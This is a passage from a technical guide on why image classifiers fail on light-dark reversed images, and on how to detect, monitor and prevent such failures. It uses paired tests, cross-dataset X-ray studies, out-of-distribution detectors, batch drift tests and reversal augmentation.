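The network is right on 400 + 560 = 960 originals (96%) and on 400 + 10 = 410 reversed images (41%). Of the 960 images it gets right in the original, it gets 560 (58%) wrong when they are reversed.

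The two accuracies alone would show a drop of 55 percentage points, but not how many answers changed from right to wrong. The drop could come from 550 answers becoming wrong and none becoming right, or from 590 becoming wrong and 40 becoming right. This range is narrow because the network gets nearly all the originals right. A network that scored 70% on both versions might never change its answer, or it might get 300 images right only in the original and another 300 right only in reverse.

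Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images before and after a slight blur. With the blur, it gets 12 images wrong that it had classified correctly and two right that it had misclassified, so its accuracy falls from 96% to 95%. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 images, the one-point drop would have a standard error of about 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance. Using the same images for both scores reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points, because differences in difficulty between images largely cancel out.

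The developer can also use the table to find the 560 images to inspect. Sorting them by class and wrong answer might show that most are 8s that the network now classifies as 3s. The 30 images in the last cell are also worth checking, since the network may have changed from one wrong answer to another. The divergence measure of invariance from the previous section detects such changes, as well as shifts in probability too small to change the answer.

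The test isolates the effect of reversal only if nothing else changes. Software that reverses an image may also recompress it or rescale its brightness, so a sensible control is to run the originals through the same software with reversal switched off. Testing pairs of transformations is also useful, because a network that works on reversed images and on blurred images may fail on images that are both reversed and blurred.

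### Test on data from another source

A transformed image only imitates the images the network will receive in use. Inverting the colors of a scan of ink on paper produces clean white strokes, but a photographed chalkboard also has dust, glare and broken lines. Images that other people collected with other equipment are more likely to contain such details.

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four public chest X-ray datasets and tested every network on all four. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. They used only one view of the chest and matched the labels for six categories, including pneumonia and "no finding". The table gives the AUROC of DenseNet-161, which was the best design for three of the four datasets when tested on images from the dataset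 it was trained on.

| Trained on | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| CheXpert | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

The network trained on MIMIC-CXR did well on its own test images but no better than guessing on the other three datasets. Another design, ResNet-101, trained on the same images, scored 0.872 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.860 on PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The internal test could not have shown which of the two networks would work on PadChest, so this is probably another case of underspecification. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the design, but they used a single random seed throughout, so it is hard to tell whether differences between networks come from their design or from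 chance.

The drops probably come from unreliable labels as well as unfamiliar images. The labels came largely from software that extracts diagnoses from written reports. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. A network that has learned one dataset's labelling errors would lose accuracy on another dataset even if the images looked the same. Some of the external scores are also based on very few cases. After the researchers selected which images to use, PadChest has only 48 images of a collapsed lung, or about five in a 10% test split.

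A drop in performance on external data therefore shows that the sources differ, but the developer still has to find out which variation is responsible. One way is to give images from one source the brightness or resolution of the other and repeat the paired test.

### Can a model tell where an image came from?

Source classification is a quick test of whether datasets differ. The developer trains a classifier on images from several datasets to predict which dataset each image came from. If it does better than guessing on new images, the datasets differ systematically, because no classifier could do so if they were random samples from the same pool. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), which revived the test for large modern datasets, traces it to work by Torralba and Efros in 2011.

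Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet-161 to tell their four X-ray datasets apart. It identified the source of 98.5% of images, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest on CheXpert, at 89.7%. The researchers suggest that the classifier used differences in scanners, image processing and text printed on the images.

Such differences are dangerous when the sources also differ in how common each disease is. In the data that Rafferty and Rajan selected, a collapsed lung accounts for about 10% of cases in CheXpert and 0.2% in PadChest. A network trained on both could learn to recognise PadChest's style and almost rule out a collapsed lung without examining the lungs. (A later section covers COVID-19 models that learned shortcuts from X-rays.)

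High source accuracy does not show that a diagnostic network uses these differences, because the source classifier was trained specifically to detect them. In the cross-dataset tests, each diagnostic network was trained on a single dataset, so recognising the source could not have helped it separate healthy patients from sick ones. The poor external scores and the high source accuracy are consistent with each other, but neither proves that site markings caused the failures.

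The differences between image collections can also be trivial. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) re-examined an experiment in which a network identified which of three web collections a photograph came from with 84.7% accuracy. Twenty people had managed only 45.4%, yet a network with just 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that the collections' images had different original sizes, and that resizing an image leaves faint traces. Networks could still classify the sources well when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

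They then compared the datasets by content. DINOv2, a network trained to give similar features to differently cropped and coloured versions of an image, converted each image to a list of numbers. An algorithm grouped these lists into as many clusters as there were datasets, without using the source labels. The clusters matched the sources barely better than chance. This is good evidence that source accuracy overstates differences in content. It does not rule out missing nuisance variations, though, because DINOv2 is trained to ignore many changes in appearance that may cause another network to fail.

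Developers can test for specific differences between datasets. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) transformed images to isolate their colour, outlines, structure, frequencies or meaning, and measured how well a classifier could tell the datasets apart using each kind of information. To check for a difference in polarity, a developer could give the classifier only the brightness of each image's border. If it can still identify the source, the datasets differ in background brightness, and a paired test can show whether that difference matters. A source classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't prove coverage, because both datasets can lack the same variation.

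### Search for failing subgroups

Subgroup discovery searches a network's results on labelled images for groups of images on which the network does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) calls such a group an "error slice" and defines it as one whose expected loss exceeds the overall expected loss by more than a chosen margin. The images in a group should also have something recognisable in common. The search needs held-out images because a network usually gets nearly all its training images right, leaving few errors to study.

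Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced an influential method with three steps. CLIP, the image-and-caption model from the previous section, first turns each held-out image into a list of numbers z, called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings. The method then sorts the images into groups by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

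where i runs over the images, j over the groups, y is the correct label and ŷ is the network's answer. If γ is zero, only the embeddings matter, so the groups reflect appearance alone. A larger γ favours groups whose members share a correct label and an answer, such as 8s that the network calls 3s.

The last step describes each group in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For a group of reversed 8s, this removes what all 8s share and leaves what is unusual about the group. Domino then compares the result with CLIP's embeddings of thousands of phrases and picks the best match, which might be "white on black".

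To measure how often Domino works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had at least one known group of inputs on which a real or simulated model did badly. Some groups were rare, others broke a correlation in the training data, and others had many wrong labels. Domino found the known groups in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of group.

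Grouping images only by their correct and predicted labels is much simpler than Domino's grouping step, and it worked better on groups that broke a correlation. Developers can do this in minutes, so it is a sensible place to start.

Newer methods rely more on named attributes. *HiBug2* (2025) first generates a list of visual attributes, then searches for combinations of them on which the network fails. Konforti and colleagues' CB-SLICE works with networks that first predict named properties, such as "red" or "water background", and then predict the label from them. It changes the predicted properties one at a time to see which affect the label most, then groups the network's errors by those properties.

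Konforti and colleagues compared several methods on four datasets with two known failing groups each. For each known group, they took the ten most typical images from the best-matching discovered group and calculated the share that belonged to the known one. These are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
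| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE also found a failure the researchers hadn't planted, in which the network misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2. But its high scores depend on labels for the properties that define the failing groups. The researchers added "red" to the digits' list of properties and the background to the birds' list. If nobody labels polarity, CB-SLICE can't identify it as the cause. Domino doesn't need these labels, so it is more useful for unexpected failures, even though it finds fewer of the known ones.

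These methods can find only groups that occur in the images they search, so they suit rare variations better than absent ones, unless the developer runs them on external data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security if it misses an important group.

Reading through the network's errors may be enough to find a rare variation. Suppose 10 of 1,000 held-out digits have reversed intensities, and the network has 7% accuracy on those and 99% on the rest. It would make about nine errors on the reversed digits and ten on the other 990. Nearly half of the 19 errors would be reversed digits, so a person would easily notice the pattern.

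### Attribution maps are weak evidence

Researchers often inspect what a network uses by drawing an attribution map, an image that shows how important each pixel was to the network's answer. In a well-known example from 2019, the map for a network that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class than the other, so the network seemed to be using it as a shortcut.

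Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such maps show what networks have learned. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the 80/20 version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common in both classes, while networks trained on the 50/50 version scored 0.89 on both test sets.

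The attribution maps barely distinguished networks that used the watermark as a clue from those that didn't. With all five mapping methods, the watermark's usual area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while training on the 80/20 or the 50/50 version explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave similar results.

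Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's importance score depends mostly on its salience, meaning how much it stands out through brightness or sharp edges, and much less on how useful it is for the task. They found a similar pattern when they varied the lightness of whole images. For networks that had learned to associate lightness with the class, AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when that association disappeared. But with four of the five methods, the importance score for lightness depended mainly on how light the test image was, whichever data the network had trained on.

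They also repeated the watermark experiment with the pixel values inverted, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This is probably because some methods multiply a pixel's influence by its value, or by its difference from a reference value that is often 0. A pixel with the value 0 then gets no importance, however much the network depends on it. If black is stored as 0, such a method could highlight the paper around a black digit and leave out the ink.

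The study used one standard type of convolutional network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations might do better. The small differences between the 80/20 and 50/50 networks were consistent, so the maps do contain some information about what the networks learned, but far too little for someone looking at a map to tell a shortcut from a harmless watermark. A network may also use the watermark's pixels to cancel out the watermark's effect on the picture, in which case a map should give them high importance.

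Attribution maps are also less useful when the missing variation is polarity, because they show which places matter but not whether the network needs them to be light or dark. A map of a dark 3 might correctly highlight the stroke without showing that the network would fail on a light stroke in the same place. Attribution maps are best used to suggest paired tests. If a map highlights a watermark, the developer can remove the watermark from held-out images and count how many answers change.

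### What the procedure cannot find

Counting and paired tests cover only the variations that someone listed. Source classification and subgroup discovery can point to an unlisted variation, but only if the collected images contain it. Collecting more inputs from real use can help, but rare variations take many inputs to find. If one input in 1,000 has an unlisted variation, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and it takes about 3,000 inputs to reduce that to 5%. Combinations are even harder to find, because two unrelated variations that each affect one input in 100 will occur together in only one in 10,000.

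The paired test also gives misleading results if the transformation changes the correct answer. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a network that correctly answers 9 fails the test, while one that still answers 6 passes. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, which would be an abnormality in a patient. Some transformations change the answer for only part of the data. A strong blur leaves a bus recognisable but can erase a hairline fracture. Before trusting the results, the developer needs someone qualified to label a sample of the transformed images from every class without seeing the original labels.

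## How can the failure be caught in operation?

The file's metadata and a few simple pixel measurements are the best first check for a known variation such as reversed intensity. General detectors of unusual inputs cover more variations, but they often miss changes of appearance when they examine one input at a time. Statistical tests on batches are more sensitive if much of the batch has changed, though collecting a batch takes time. All of these methods can correctly flag a change that hasn't reduced the network's accuracy.

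### Checks that need no learning

In medical images, the field that records polarity is called Photometric Interpretation. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026) gives it two main values for greyscale images. MONOCHROME1 means that software should display the lowest pixel value as white, and MONOCHROME2 means black. If a network's training images were all MONOCHROME2, software can convert a MONOCHROME1 image by subtracting each pixel value from the highest possible one, which is 4,095 for a 12-bit image. The rule about white and black applies after any contrast adjustment, so software that inverts the pixel values before applying the file's contrast settings can select the wrong range of greys.

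This check fails when the field is wrong or missing. Converting a DICOM file to an ordinary picture format can remove the field. Another program may also have inverted the pixels without updating the field, and inverting them again then causes the failure the check was meant to prevent. The field also describes only how the file stores brightness, so two brain scans can both be MONOCHROME2 even though the same fluid is dark in one and light in the other.

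Where there is no such field, reversal can sometimes be detected from the pixels. Reversing an image mirrors its histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness. A threshold on average brightness would catch nearly every reversed MNIST digit, but it would be useless for the equalised traffic signs in the second section, whose histograms barely change under reversal.

Border pixels help identify the background only when it reaches the edge of the image. If someone photographs a white page on a dark desk, the border is dark even though the writing is dark on light. X-ray software may also create a dark border by padding an image with black to make it square. DICOM has a field for the value of padding pixels, so a program can leave them out of the average if the field is filled in correctly.

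### Scores for single inputs

A general detector scores how unusual each input is and flags those whose score is beyond a threshold. Three common scores use quantities the network already computes. Let s_k be the network's score for class k, and let z be the list of features just before the final layer.

The maximum softmax probability is the network's confidence in its answer, and a low value counts as unusual:

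MSP(x) = max_k [exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)]

The energy score uses the overall size of the class scores, and a high value counts as unusual:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(s_k)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average μ_k in the training data:

M(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has 0.1, and they are uncorrelated. An input 2 units from the class average on the first feature has a distance of 4, while an input 1 unit away on the second has a distance of 100.

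When all the class scores fall by the same amount, the confidence stays the same but the energy rises. With two classes, scores of 10 and 8 give 88% confidence and an energy of −10.1, while scores of 2 and 0 give the same confidence and an energy of −2.1. The energy score can therefore catch a reversed image that activates few of the network's features, such as one whose light strokes don't activate a detector for dark strokes.

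Neither score helps if the network is confident and wrong. This can happen with the networks without biases in the third section, because reversing an image changes the sign of every class score. If the scores for three classes are 6, 0 and −6, the reversed image gets −6, 0 and 6. The confidence is 99.8% and the energy is −6.0 for both images, although the answer has changed from the first class to the third.

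More ordinary networks can be confident for a different reason. In the brightness example from the same section, a term that training never tested shifted the score of every reversed image by −0.6a. If a is 20, the shift is −12, so reversing an image of a 3 that scored 2 changes its score to −10. With the usual conversion to probabilities, the network gives the original image an 88% probability of being a 3 and the reversed image a 99.995% probability of being an 8.

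Distance in feature space can catch some of these cases, because the features of a reversed image may be far from those of every class. But they may also be close to those of another class. In a network without biases, reversing an image changes its features from z to −z. If training has placed the 3s around some point and the 8s around its opposite, a reversed 3 lands among the 8s, and all three scores look normal.

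### What do recent benchmarks measure?

Most research on these detectors is about finding inputs from new classes, not unfamiliar variations of known ones. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that standard out-of-distribution detection treats familiar classes with a changed appearance as normal because the classifier ought to recognise them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports results on a "full-spectrum" benchmark, which includes images of changed appearance in the normal set, so a detector scores lower if it flags a reversed digit.

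Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD* that medical detectors should flag changes of appearance. Medical training data is often too scarce to make a network robust, so recognising an unfamiliar image may be more useful than trying to classify it. Their benchmark includes surgical videos with smoke and brain scans made with a different scanner setting. They tested 24 detection methods and found that the best methods for everyday photographs are likely to be poor choices for medical images.

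Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested detectors of distribution shift on images from a different source than the training data. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only classes that the collections share. On the UC Merced collection, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for a ResNet-18 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer.

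The table compares the ResNet-18's detection results on UC Merced with the results that *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports on new classes. The figures are AUROC scores for separating changed images from normal ones.

| Detector | New classes, CIFAR-10 network | New classes, ImageNet network | Same classes, aerial photographs from another source |
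|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Largest class score | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.84 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |

The Mahalanobis distance did worst on new classes and best on the aerial photographs, so a detector's rank on new classes is a poor guide to how well it detects changes of appearance. All six detectors that Almansour and Tonguz report for this test scored between 0.71 and 0.77. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other kind.

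These detectors are weak, but their scores are low partly because the test rewards flagging images that the network classifies correctly. The ResNet-18 still classified 84% of the UC Merced photographs correctly, so an ideal detector of errors would leave most of them unflagged and score poorly. The collections also differ in many ways at once, and reversal alone may be easier or harder to detect than that mix of differences. An operator worried about reversal should test the detector on reversed copies of held-out images, as in the paired test of the previous section.

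### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the variation is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are reversed, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 reversed ones and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of inputs are reversed, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the normal ones, the share of true alarms is

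πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When the share of reversed inputs, π, is small, the false-alarm rate f affects the share of alarms that are true far more than the detection rate t does. Raising t to 100% would increase that share only from 16% to 17%, whereas lowering f from 5% to 1% would increase it to 49%. If 20% of inputs were reversed, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be true.

Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. If both have the rates above and their errors are unrelated, they agree in flagging 90% of reversed inputs and only 0.25% of normal ones, so 78% of the joint alarms are true. Two scores from the same network probably fail on many of the same images, so it is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a metadata field and the brightness of the border.

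Grouping alarms by source also helps. If one scanner reverses all its images and no other scanner reverses any, the detector flags 95% of that scanner's images and 5% of the others'. A person checking alarms one at a time would find most of them false, but counting alarms for each scanner would reveal the problem within a few dozen images.

### Tests on batches

A two-sample test formalises this comparison. It takes a reference sample of normal inputs and a batch of recent ones, and computes the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both came from the same distribution. The test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

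Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Images have too many pixels for most tests to work well on them directly, so the researchers first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers. The best method overall used the class probabilities from the network in operation, which cost nothing extra to compute. It then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to each class's probability separately. The KS test finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions:

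Z = max_v |F_ref(v) − F_batch(v)|

where F(v) is the share of inputs with a probability of at most v for that class. With ten classes there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the method divides the level by ten and requires a p-value below 0.005 for at least one class.

The gap needed for an alarm is then about 1.73 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n is the size of the batch and m the size of the reference sample. With a reference sample of 10,000, this is 0.17 for a batch of 100 and 0.057 for a batch of 1,000. If 10% of the batch is reversed, the reversed images can create a gap of at most about 0.10, even if their probabilities lie entirely outside the normal range. That gap can trigger an alarm with a batch of 1,000, but usually not with a batch of 100. If 1% is reversed, the gap is at most about 0.01, and the test needs around 60,000 images in each sample to detect it.

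Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered 10%, 50% or all of the images in a batch. The table gives the share of shifts that the best method detected, averaged over changes such as noise, rotation and the removal of one class.

| Images altered | Batch of 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 24% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 52% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
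| 100% | 26% | 61% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The tests did not include reversal, and the averages combine results for very different changes. With 1,000 images, the method detected medium rotations, shifts and zooms 90% of the time, but the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

Batch tests can catch failures that single-input scores miss. Hosseini and colleagues' LeNet-5 classified too many reversed digits as 4s and 6s. Each of those answers could look normal and confident on its own, but far too many 4s in a batch would look abnormal. However, batch tests also raise an alarm when there is a harmless change in how often each digit occurs.

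Another option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which tests all the numbers together. It uses a similarity k(x, y) that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the batch − 2 × average k between them

If both samples come from one distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. To get a p-value, the test repeatedly pools the two samples, splits them at random, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original. This approach did about as well as separate KS tests, although Rabanser and colleagues had expected it to do better.

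Later work hasn't produced a single best test. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that flexible tests such as KS and MMD often need large samples and lose power when there are many features. Almansour and Tonguz tried eight tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. For the ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the Cramér–von Mises test detected the change consistently even with 16 photographs, while a test based on the Hellinger distance rarely detected it with small windows. The ranking of the tests varied with the network and the source of the photographs.

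Every photograph in those windows came from the new source, which is the easiest case for a batch test. A drone that takes one photograph a second would need about a minute to fill a window of 64, and it may already have acted on wrong answers by then. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test at a significance level of 0.05 can raise more than one a day when nothing has changed.

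### Finding what shifted

After a batch alarm, the operator has to find out what changed. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) presents a network trained to identify which features have shifted in a table of data. A feature is a column, or a single pixel if the table holds images. The network summarises each column of the reference and recent data using averages, histograms and learned statistics that also cover relations between columns. A second part of the network compares the two summaries and estimates the probability that each column has shifted.

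The researchers trained the method on 1,350 datasets with simulated shifts and tested it on other datasets and mostly different shifts. One test shift replaced x with 1 − x in 5%, 10% or 25% of the columns. The F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the shifted columns and flags few others, averaged 0.89 across the tests. An older method, DataFix, was about as accurate but took 36 times as long on average.

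Reversing a whole image violates Barrabés and colleagues' assumption that at most some of the columns have shifted. They assume this because, if all the columns had shifted, there would be no way to tell a fault from a natural difference between the datasets. An operator could instead build a table with one row per image and columns for border brightness, sharpness, file size, scanner and so on, so that reversal would shift only the brightness columns. This approach is untested, but with a few dozen columns, even a separate KS test on each would be a reasonable start.

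Looking at examples may be quicker. Rabanser and colleagues trained a source classifier, like those in the previous section, on recent and reference images and then displayed the images it most confidently labelled as recent. If these are negatives, the cause is obvious. The technique also revealed an unexpected difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which should be random samples of the same digits. Many of the most distinctive images were 6s, which lean slightly to the right in the training set but are more open and centred in the test set. The classifier needs plenty of data, though, and did badly with batches of 100 or fewer images.

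### Has accuracy fallen?

The tilted 6s did not harm the digit classifier. Rabanser and colleagues found another harmless shift in photographs of objects on a turntable. The reference images covered one half of the rotation and the new images covered the other half. The test correctly detected the difference, but accuracy stayed the same. The same shift can also harm one network more than another, as happened with the aerial photographs. Conversely, under concept shift, accuracy can fall while the inputs stay the same.

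Measuring accuracy requires some correct labels. Average confidence is not a safe substitute, because a network can be as confident on reversed images as on normal ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a classifier trained to distinguish recent data from reference data, labelling the images it most confidently identifies as recent, and checking the network's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless shifts with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the method selects the most unusual images, so accuracy on them may be well below accuracy on all recent inputs and serves only as a warning sign.

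A random sample gives an unbiased estimate but, as in the search for unlisted variations, can easily miss a rare failure. The operator can do better by sampling flagged and unflagged inputs separately and weighting the results. In the base-rate example, suppose the network is right on 99% of normal images and 7% of reversed ones, as in the first section. Its accuracy is about 84% on the 590 flagged images and 99% on the other 9,410, so

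overall accuracy = 0.059 × 84% + 0.941 × 99% ≈ 98%

The overall figure has fallen by less than a point, but the low accuracy among flagged images shows that some of them need attention.

### What to do after an alarm

Correcting the input is the best response when the cause is certain and reversible. Inverting an image's pixel values loses no information, since inverting them again restores the original: 1 − (1 − x) = x. Sharpening a blurred image, however, can't restore detail that the blur has erased. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the right intervention can differ even between shifts of the same general type, which is a reason to identify the variation before acting.

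Automatic correction needs a much more precise check than a warning does. If software reversed all 590 flagged images in the base-rate example, it would repair 95 and spoil 495. The network would then receive 500 images in the wrong polarity instead of 100. Automatic correction makes sense when it relies on a reliable metadata field, but not when it relies on a general detector. A later section discusses mapping every input to one standard polarity. If the alarms come from one scanner or began with a software update, it is better to fix the fault at its source.

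A network should abstain, or give no answer, when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer and something else can take over. A program that sorts scanned forms can set a page aside. A car's pedestrian detector can't just stop answering, so the car needs a safe fallback such as slowing down.

Referring the input to a person makes sense when mistakes are serious, a delay is acceptable and there are few enough alarms to review. With 590 alarms in every 10,000 inputs, reviewers would spend most of their time on normal images and might start to dismiss alarms without looking. The operator can raise the threshold or send the most unusual inputs first. Reviewers should also be able to switch the image's polarity, because people find some negatives, especially of faces, hard to read.

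Collecting labels is the right response when alarms persist but their cause or effect is unclear. It doesn't help with the current input, so the operator may need to abstain or refer cases in the meantime. The labels show whether accuracy has fallen and on which inputs, and they can later serve as training data. The developer should keep some of them out of training to test the repaired network.

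## Which training variations prevent the failure?

Training prevents the failure if it includes the missing variation or something very similar. A developer who expects images with light and dark reversed can reverse some of the training images at random, which takes almost no extra work. Changing brightness, contrast or gamma doesn't have the same effect, because none of these makes the darker of two areas the lighter one. Brain scans can differ in many ways in which regions are light and which are dark, so a developer can train on synthetic scans in which each region has a random brightness.

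### Random reversal

Random reversal is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the inputs with their labels kept. It adds one step to ordinary training. Each time the training algorithm loads an image x with label y, it does the following:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. If u is less than a chosen probability p, replace x with 1 − x. Otherwise leave x as it is.
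3. Update the weights using the resulting image and the label y.

The draw is fresh on every pass through the data, so most images eventually appear in both polarities. On average, training then lowers

R_p(f) = (1 − p) × R(f) + p × R′(f)

where R is the average loss on the original images and R′ the average loss on their negatives. With p = 0 this is ordinary training. With any larger p, errors on negatives count.

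If the network is flexible enough to fit both polarities, both averages can approach zero and the value of p matters little. If it isn't, p sets the trade-off between them. Setting p to the share of reversed images expected in use matches the training loss to the loss in use, but a very small p may leave the network with too few reversed images to learn from. Over 50 passes, about 0.5% of the images never appear reversed when p = 0.1, compared with about 60% when p = 0.01.

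There is some evidence that training examples of a variation can prevent the failure even when they are rare. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on photographs altered with a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered specks). They varied the share of noise in the mixture, and the networks' error on noisy images stayed low unless that share was almost zero.

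In another experiment, the researchers drew 100,000 random alterations from AugMix, a scheme that layers simple changes such as rotation and solarising. They ranked these by similarity to the distortions in the test, then trained networks on different subsets. Compared with using the full mixture, using only the most similar alterations improved accuracy by about one percentage point, while using only the least similar lowered it by about five. Including suitable alterations therefore mattered more than using them often.

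These results may not carry over fully to reversal, which changes nearly every pixel and may take more training to learn than specks do. A reasonable approach is to start with p = 0.5 and lower it only if accuracy on the usual polarity drops, measuring accuracy for both polarities on held-out images each time.

The probability p of reversing an image's polarity should be the same for every class and every source of images. Otherwise reversal can become a clue to the class, as the sketch style did in Kempf and colleagues' experiment. If polarity already correlates with the label, only p = 0.5 removes the correlation completely. With p = 0.1, a network could still use polarity to predict the digit correctly 90% of the time.

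*SAMCell* describes a network that outlines cells in microscope images. Cells look bright on a dark background under dark-field microscopes and dark on a brighter background under phase-contrast ones, so the developers inverted training images at random to cover both. They say earlier work seldom does this. They also varied brightness, but only between 95% and 105% of the original. They credit inversion with helping the network generalise, but report no comparison that isolates its effect. The thermal-camera experiment in the second section is stronger evidence because it compared detectors trained with and without inverted copies.

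Cellpose-SAM, a newer program for the same task, builds on a large pretrained vision network. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's *CellPose* page lists contrast inversions, noise, blur and reordered colour channels among the variations it can handle. An independent comparison, *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data*, found that Cellpose-SAM outlined substantially more cells than three other programs on phase-contrast images of mouse melanoma cells. This result supports the program's general quality, but a test on one type of image can't show whether it works equally well when the contrast is inverted.

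### Brightness, contrast and gamma keep the order

Many training pipelines already vary the brightness and contrast of images, so a developer might assume that they cover reversal too. They do not, however wide the range. Suppose one pixel has the value a and another has a higher value b. Three common changes have these effects:

- Brightness adds a constant c, so the difference between the pixels is still b − a.
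- Contrast multiplies by a positive number k, usually around mid-grey, so the difference becomes k(b − a), which is still positive.
- Gamma raises each value to a positive power γ. For values between 0 and 1, the higher value always stays higher.

All three are increasing functions, and applying one increasing function after another gives a third. Clipping values at 0 or 1 can make two pixels equal but cannot swap them. Reversal is a decreasing function, so no sequence of these changes can produce it. For a dark stroke on light paper, the values are:

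| Change | Stroke | Paper | Lighter area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 | Paper |
| Brightness raised by 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Paper |
| Contrast halved | 0.35 | 0.70 | Paper |
| Gamma of 2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | Paper |
| Solarised above 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Stroke |
| Reversed | 0.80 | 0.10 | Stroke |

Solarising inverts only the pixels above a threshold, so it can make a dark stroke lighter than its background. Some ready-made augmentation schemes, including AugMix, use solarising, so a network trained with them has had some exposure to swapped intensities. But solarising doesn't always swap them. For example, if it inverts only the paper, a paper value of 0.7 becomes 0.3, which is still lighter than a stroke with a value of 0.2.

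Varying the contrast works very well for the purpose it serves. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, tested thirteen pretrained networks on ImageNet photographs with reduced contrast. They set the contrast to c per cent with the formula

x_c = (c / 100) × x + (1 − c / 100) / 2

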